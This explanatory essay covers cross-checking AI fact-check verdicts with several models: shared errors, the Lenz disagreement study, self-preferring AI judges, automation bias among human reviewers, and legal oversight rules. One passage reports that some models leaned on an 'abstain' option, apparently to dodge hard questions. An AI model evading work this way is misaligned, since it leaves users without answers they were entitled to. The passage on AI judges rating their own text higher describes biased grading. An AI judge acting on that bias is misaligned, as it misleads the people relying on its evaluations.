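Someone who doubts a verdict can put the same claim to a different model. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm GWI in which British business leaders reported doing this. Of them, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. Asking one model the same question again exposes only errors that the model makes some of the time. A second model can also expose an error that the first makes every time, unless it makes the same error.

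### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three checkers label claims true or false and each is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes the others no more likely to be wrong about the same claim. The majority is wrong if exactly two checkers are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

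If three checkers are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong on 2.8% of claims. The figure stays at 10% if the checkers always make the same mistakes.

Now suppose that 6% of claims mislead all three, perhaps because a false story has spread widely online. To have an overall error rate of 10%, each checker must be wrong on about 4.3% of the remaining claims (0.04 / 0.94). If those errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.53% of the remaining claims, which gives a total of:

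0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0053 = 0.065

| Errors | Majority wrong | Verdict unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 6% of claims mislead all three | 6.5% | 89% | 6.8% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 100% | 10% |

As the checkers share more errors, unanimous verdicts become more common but less reliable. The supermarket that needs 98% certainty could act on a unanimous verdict in the first row but not in the second. It could not tell from the verdicts alone which row described its checkers.

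### How often models make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% of them when their errors are independent and 4.2% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. The second checker rejects 90% of the false claims that the first one accepts if the errors are independent, but only 58% if the correlation is 0.36.

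A common precaution is to choose a second model from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example above, that difference would lower the share of false claims both models accept only from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured benefit was also small. With one type of classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer learns much more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the brands differ.

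Different language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. These models are now old, but the results give no reason to expect newer, more accurate models to share fewer errors.

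Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, a standard formula is:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

The average correlation among its nine judges was 0.391, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine were right on 290 items, so up to 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, although the reference label may be wrong for some of the 51. The invented example in which 6% of claims mislead everyone implies a correlation of about 0.57, which is high but within the range for pairs on this panel (0.16 to 0.60).

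Models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, measured agreement on 27,842 items and found a median of 0.498 after correcting for chance. After also adjusting for the difficulty of each item, Zinner found a median correlation of −0.018, which is close to zero. This is good evidence that the models are not all near-copies of one another, though a newer test of ten model services still left a small positive link between families.

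When models agree on a wrong answer, the cause may be a shared flaw or the difficulty of the claim. Unanimity on a hard claim is equally risky either way, but the remedy differs. If difficulty causes most joint errors, changing the vendor won't remove them, and users should be most cautious about agreement on claims that would also be hard for a person.

### Panels that read each other's reviews

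Scientific conferences assign several reviewers to each paper, so they are a useful test of whether models correct one another. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) describes a study of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but a panel of eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers. Together, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans.

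The models then went through the later stages of a review, including a rebuttal and a discussion. Their judgments converged, and their shared errors persisted. None of six remedies, such as using more varied models or discouraging conformity, both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a case from the same study in which nine models adjudicated a paper that a conference had rejected. After reading reviews by other models, all nine recommended accepting it. When they received the original human reviews instead, a majority recommended rejection. Across the study, all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews and 5.8% when given human reviews.

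Some of that gap is expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. A conference can also reject a good paper, so the nine adjudicators were not necessarily wrong. But the case shows that nine matching verdicts can come from one set of inputs. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* provides similar evidence, since its models changed their answers after seeing unanimous wrong ones. A user who wants a second opinion should therefore give the second model the claim without the first model's verdict, reasons or choice of sources.

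### Whether AI judges favour their own kind

Sometimes the second model grades the first one's answer. Gorbett and colleagues cite 2024 research by Panickssery and others, which found that AI judges rate their own text more highly than text from other sources. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. In some cases, it greatly overrated models from its own company.

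Even without a preference for familiar writing, a judge model that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct when another model gives it, and will mark the right answer as an error. A small model that relies on its own knowledge is therefore a poor check on a stronger one.

Evidence of self-preference in real peer reviews is mixed. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes data from the detection company Pangram, in which AI-written reviews scored fully human papers about a point higher, out of five, than fully AI-generated ones. This is evidence against self-preference, but the AI-generated papers may have been weak enough to score lower even if the reviews mildly favoured them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Reviews written with AI help were associated with higher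 ratings, but mostly for rejected papers. Among accepted papers, the association was negligible or slightly negative. This could mean that AI-aided reviews are lenient towards weak papers, whether people or AI wrote them.

### The Lenz study

Most of this research counts shared errors on questions with known answers. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, from July 2026, measures how often current models disagree about claims that people want checked. The researchers took the 1,000 most recent eligible claims submitted to the Lenz fact-checking service, none from before May 2026, and rewrote them in neutral language. Five models judged each claim once as of the date the user submitted it:

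- Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic)
- GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI)
- Gemini 3.1 Pro with search (Google)
- Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity)
- Grok 4.5 (xAI)

All five models could search the web. Each wrote a short justification, chose "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False", and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a usable answer on 145 claims, so an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, replaced it on those claims. Three claims still lacked a complete set of verdicts, which left 997.

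| Verdicts on a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 365 | 37% |
| Furthest apart by one step | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps | 75 | 8% |
| "True" against "False" | 34 | 3% |

At least two of the five models disagreed on 63% of claims, and on 23% two verdicts were two or more steps apart. Pairs of models agreed on anywhere from 49% of claims (Gemini and Sonar) to 76% (Gemini and Grok). All five models agreed about half the time when most of them chose "True" or "False", but only 5% to 11% of the time when most chose one of the three middle labels.

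The study summarises agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same claim, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to claims at random. The version for ordered labels gives more weight to verdicts that are further apart. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The panel's alpha was 0.77. Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

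Disagreement also limits how accurate the models can be. If each claim has only one correct label, the five models' average accuracy is highest when the most common verdict is always right, and even then it would be only about 77%.

Lenz states that confidence does not reliably indicate whether the panel will agree, but its own results qualify that. The table groups the claims by the lowest confidence any of the five models gave. The middle row was calculated from the published totals.

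| Lowest confidence on the claim | Claims | Any disagreement | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 451 | 36% | 3% |
| 7 or 8 | 397 | about 86% | about 35% |
| 6 or less | 149 | 86% | 54% |

The models rarely disagreed seriously when all of them were very confident, but often did when at least one was not. A high score from a single model is much less informative, since 76% of all scores were 9 or 10. The models also use the scale differently, and the alpha for their confidence scores was only 0.44.

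A low score from one model may still be a useful warning. Claude Fable 5, or its replacement, gave a score of 6 or less on 121 of the 149 claims in the last row. GPT-5.6-Sol gave scores that low on only four claims in the whole study. The study measured agreement, not calibration, so it doesn't show that confident, unanimous verdicts were correct.

### Objections to the Lenz study

The study has no reference labels, as Lenz acknowledges, so it cannot show which model was right or how often a majority was wrong. It also ran each claim only once per model, so some of the disagreement may come from models whose answers vary between runs.

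The labels also overlap. On 40% of claims the verdicts were only one step apart, which may reflect different ideas of where "True" ends and "Mostly True" begins. The claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" received "True", "Mostly True" and "False", perhaps because the models differed over what counts as illegal. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how much agreement depends on the question. The correlations between three models' verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93 when they checked reviews against a list of planted errors, but 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide, without an answer key, whether a criticism of a paper was justified.

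The models also had no way to abstain. If no available evidence settles a claim, a model should decline to rule, and forcing a verdict makes shared uncertainty look like disagreement. Lenz defends requiring a verdict, arguing that models differ in how willing they are to abstain, that users need an answer, and that a low confidence score can express doubt.

Critics had raised this about the first version of the study in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a Hacker News thread by kostaj. In that version, the models had to return one of four labels without any explanation, and some had no web search. A commenter pointed out that a model without search had no way to check one of the claims, that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. On another claim, that incomplete forms are among the most common reasons for rejected Egyptian visa applications,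 the models split between "true" and "mostly true", which are almost the same answer.

Replying for the study, kostaj said that some models had used an "abstain" option heavily in an early test, apparently to avoid hard questions. Kostaj also said that two models had given opposite verdicts, "true" and "false", on 21% of the claims. In the July version, with search, written reasoning and definitions for the labels, the figure was 3%. Lenz warns against comparing the two versions because they use different rating scales, and the claims and models also changed. Still, such a large drop suggests that the critics were right about the first version and that its design caused much of the sharpest disagreement.

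Commenters also suspected a commercial motive, since Lenz sells fact-checking and benefits if people distrust a single chatbot. The company has published its claims, the models' answers and its code, so others can check the counts. The choice of claims and labels is harder to correct for. The claims came from Lenz's users, and other people's claims might produce more or less disagreement.

### What to infer from disagreement and unanimity

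If two models give incompatible verdicts, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, and the truth need not lie between them. The user should first check that both models read the claim the same way and judged it as of the same date, then compare their sources. A difference between neighbouring labels such as "True" and "Mostly True" may need no further work if the user would act the same way on either.

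Disagreement between models is also a practical reason to refer a case to a person. If two checkers are each wrong on 10% of both true and false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they would disagree on about 11.5% of claims, and a person would review those. The reviews would cover 58% of the first checker's errors. The other 42% would go unreviewed because the second checker would make the same errors.

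When models agree, their verdict deserves more trust than a single model's, provided they are reasonably accurate and do not share all their errors. A newsroom can measure how much more by testing the models on the 300 claims it has already labelled. If two models agree on 250 of them and are wrong on ten of those, 4% of their agreed verdicts are wrong, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. This is a much better estimate than the product of the two models' error rates, which assumes that their errors are independent.

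Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no labels. The user gives both models a claim and its exact opposite in separate sessions, such as "The regulator found salmonella in the factory's samples" and "The regulator did not find salmonella in the factory's samples". If both models accept both statements, both have made an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

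When models agree on a single claim, the user should also check which sources they cite. If three models call the Brackwell accusation "supported" and all cite the same newspaper article, the user has three readings of one article and still needs to look for the regulator's report. If all three cite that report and answer "refuted", their agreement is good evidence that they read it correctly, but no additional evidence that the regulator's tests were sound.

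## Giving a human reviewer the last word

When doubt remains after these checks, organisations often have a person approve or reject the tool's verdict. This protects people only if the reviewer can tell a wrong verdict from a right one. Reviewers fail at this when automation bias leads them to accept wrong verdicts or distrust leads them to reject right ones.

Suppose the Brackwell checker wrongly returns "supported" for the salmonella story. A reviewer who approves that verdict even though the regulator's report is open on the same screen shows automation bias. A colleague who has seen the tool make several mistakes that week might overrule it when it correctly returns "refuted".

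### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills that they no longer practise but may need in an emergency. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

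A reviewer who handles 50 verdicts a day from a tool that is right 98% of the time sees about one error a day. If the tool is right 99.8% of the time, that falls to one error every ten working days. Someone who approved everything unread would also be right 98% or 99.8% of the time, so a manager cannot identify careful reviewers by their accuracy.

False alarms encourage the opposite mistake because people learn to ignore the checker, as Hobbs and Hinson warn. In the newsroom example with 10,000 claims, half of the "false" flags were wrong, so a reporter who began to dismiss them unread would print a false claim half the time.

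### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real tools are wrong much less often, so these results do not predict how radiologists would perform in a clinic.

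In an early experiment with a language model, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 ordinary American readers 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023). Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by either people or ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly rated 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as uncertain. Of the 20 true headlines, it rated three as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

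The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, although only two headlines produced that result.

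The human checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT gave few clear answers about those headlines. Much of ChatGPT's poor performance may therefore reflect its own errors rather than people's distrust of AI. The model is also long out of date. But an "unsure" verdict apparently made some readers more willing to believe a false story, so designers cannot assume that readers will treat that verdict as neutral.

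Professionals trained to evaluate AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

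Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it. It also had no group working without AI.

### Sources that look convincing

Opening the cited sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive to a reviewer, even though it should help them catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a tool that searches guidelines and textbooks. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

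Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table shows what they did when CORA's answer could have changed the result.

| | Judged at least one source supportive | Judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

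When physicians thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. These counts are small, and the researchers did not control which sources looked supportive, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder. The physicians also had a second chance at each question, which could have improved their accuracy even without CORA.

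The physicians missed more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 cases when CORA was right, and abandoned a right one in 17 cases when CORA was wrong. CORA's own answers were right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by always copying it. But they would also have repeated all of its errors, including 31 that they avoided by keeping their own answers.

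### Confidence scores and combined accuracy

People and a tool can do better together than either alone, particularly if people judge the cases where the tool is weakest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. Their fact-checking model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

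The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of several online workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, the workers were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. When the workers also saw the model's search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

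The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The gain also depends on having several workers per sentence. Based on the published figures, the combined accuracy with a single worker who sees the evidence would be about 89.8%.

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, showing workers different combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. Only search results with quoted evidence clearly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its verdict and confidence score did significantly worse than workers without help. Those who saw the verdict alone also did worse, but that drop could be due to chance. The screen described the model's confidence on these sentences as low, so a low score was not enough to protect workers from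 the model's errors, though the experiment doesn't prove that the score itself caused the harm.

With practice, the workers' average accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them the model's full output with its verdict and score made them less accurate than they were without help. An organisation should therefore repeat such a test as its reviewers gain experience.

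Other experiments suggest that the effect of a score depends on how people see it and where it comes from. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence reduced clinicians' trust in the tool and made them take longer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The half who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The rating was the average from three models of different families, so it was in effect a second opinion. The trial cannot separate the rating's effect from that of the benchmark figure.

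### Explanations that help readers catch errors

A written explanation can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI prediction and then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect against this.

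In April 2026, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a way to measure whether an explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader judges each answer once without the explanation and once with it. This sorts the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers that the reader accepted without the explanation (*a*)
- wrong answers that the reader rejected without it (*b*)
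- right answers that the reader accepted without it (*c*)
- right answers that the reader rejected without it (*d*).

For each group, the researchers calculate the share of answers that readers judge correctly with the explanation, and then take the average:

verifiability = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 4

A reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. On this measure, the same reader scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, no better than guessing.

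In one study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The explanations gave no visible help, and because each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, they may have made no difference.

In the larger tests, three language models stood in for human readers. More accurate models tended to produce less verifiable explanations, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Before the small model Tulu 3.1 was trained to write answers people prefer, its explanations helped readers catch about 72% of the wrong school-mathematics answers they had first accepted. After that training, the figure was about 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong explanations sound more fluent.

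They also ranked a model's answers by its confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain, without changing their content. If this hedging worked, applying it to only some of the answers should have helped most, because readers would then distrust the wrong ones. In most settings, hedging all the answers or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. The models' confidence often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, so both were hedged.

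Adding new information worked better. For mathematics, another model compared the answer with alternative answers and rewrote the explanation to point out where the answers conflicted. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each statement and marked the doubtful ones. These methods raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.09. But the model readers' judgments matched the students' only moderately, and no people took part in the tests on factual questions.

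In the Brackwell case, the statement "salmonella may have been the cause" would give a reviewer little to check. It would be more useful to write that the March article reports only a suspicion and that the regulator's May report says every sample tested negative, because the reviewer can open both documents.

### A procedure for reviewers

Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the tool's. They can start with the documents the tool found, as the workers in Jain and colleagues' study did, but they should also run at least one search of their own in case the tool missed something. If the two verdicts differ, reviewers should write down which document settles the matter before changing their own.

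The evidence for having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer is encouraging but limited. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making an initial decision reduced overreliance, but Zhu and colleagues note that such measures have not made people better at choosing when to rely on AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians received the AI's view as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, but neither clearly did better than the AI alone. People may also stick to their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to conflicting AI advice.

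A reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to overrule the tool. If a manager assigns one person 100 cases for an eight-hour day, each gets less than five minutes, which is hardly enough to open three sources. Rejecting the tool's result should not take more paperwork than accepting it, because otherwise reviewers can finish sooner by agreeing.

An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. Suppose reviewers check 500 verdicts, of which ten are wrong, and catch seven of the errors. Their catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 28 points. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to 9 points, and the organisation can use the measured catch rate in the acceptance rule. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as a genuine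 quotation that does not support the claim. Someone has to remove them before anyone acts on the verdicts. The measured rate may still be too high, because reviewers may stay more alert when they see errors more often.

The organisation should also track overrides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it. The table applies this method to an invented example with 1,000 reviewed verdicts.

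| | Tool right (950) | Tool wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed the tool | 930 | 20 |
| Reviewer overruled the tool | 20 | 30 |

The reviewers caught 60% of the tool's 50 errors but also overruled 20 correct verdicts, so the number of wrong decisions fell from 50 to 40. The override rate would still have been 5% if all 50 overrides had been mistakes. To estimate these error counts, a second person has to recheck a random sample without knowing what the tool or the first reviewer decided.

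People affected by a decision often know things the reviewer doesn't, so they need a way to appeal. They should receive the verdict, the reasons and the sources, and someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. Successful appeals reveal errors but are a poor measure of the error rate. If 40 of 1,000 rejected claimants appeal and 20 win, at least 2% of the rejections were wrong, but nobody has checked the other 960. Claimants whom the tool wrongly approved have no reason to appeal.

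### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. These duties would not normally apply to a newsroom's fact-checking tool. Article 13 requires instructions that help the organisation using the system to interpret its output and that state its accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

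The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should check which date applies to their systems. The articles set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors either, since wrong advice misled physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

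The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software, issued in January 2026, interprets a US law that exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition of the exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The developer does not have to prove that clinicians do this review or that it helps them catch errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged every source they were given, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones.

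The Tenth Circuit published its rule on court filings on 18 September 2026, adopted it on 20 November and will apply it from 1 January 2027, according to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian report that draws on court documents and Reuters. Lawyers, and people who represent themselves, must certify that a person has checked that every cited authority exists, that the quotations are accurate and that the decisions support the arguments. The last requirement would cover the false descriptions of real cases in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

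Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the court can refuse to consider the affected argument, strike the document or dismiss the appeal, and can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees. Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough.

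A signed certificate makes someone responsible for the check, and the threat of sanctions gives that person a reason to take care. The certificate does not record how long the check took or whether the signer read the cases in full. A lawyer can also certify a filing honestly after misreading a case the same way the AI tool did.
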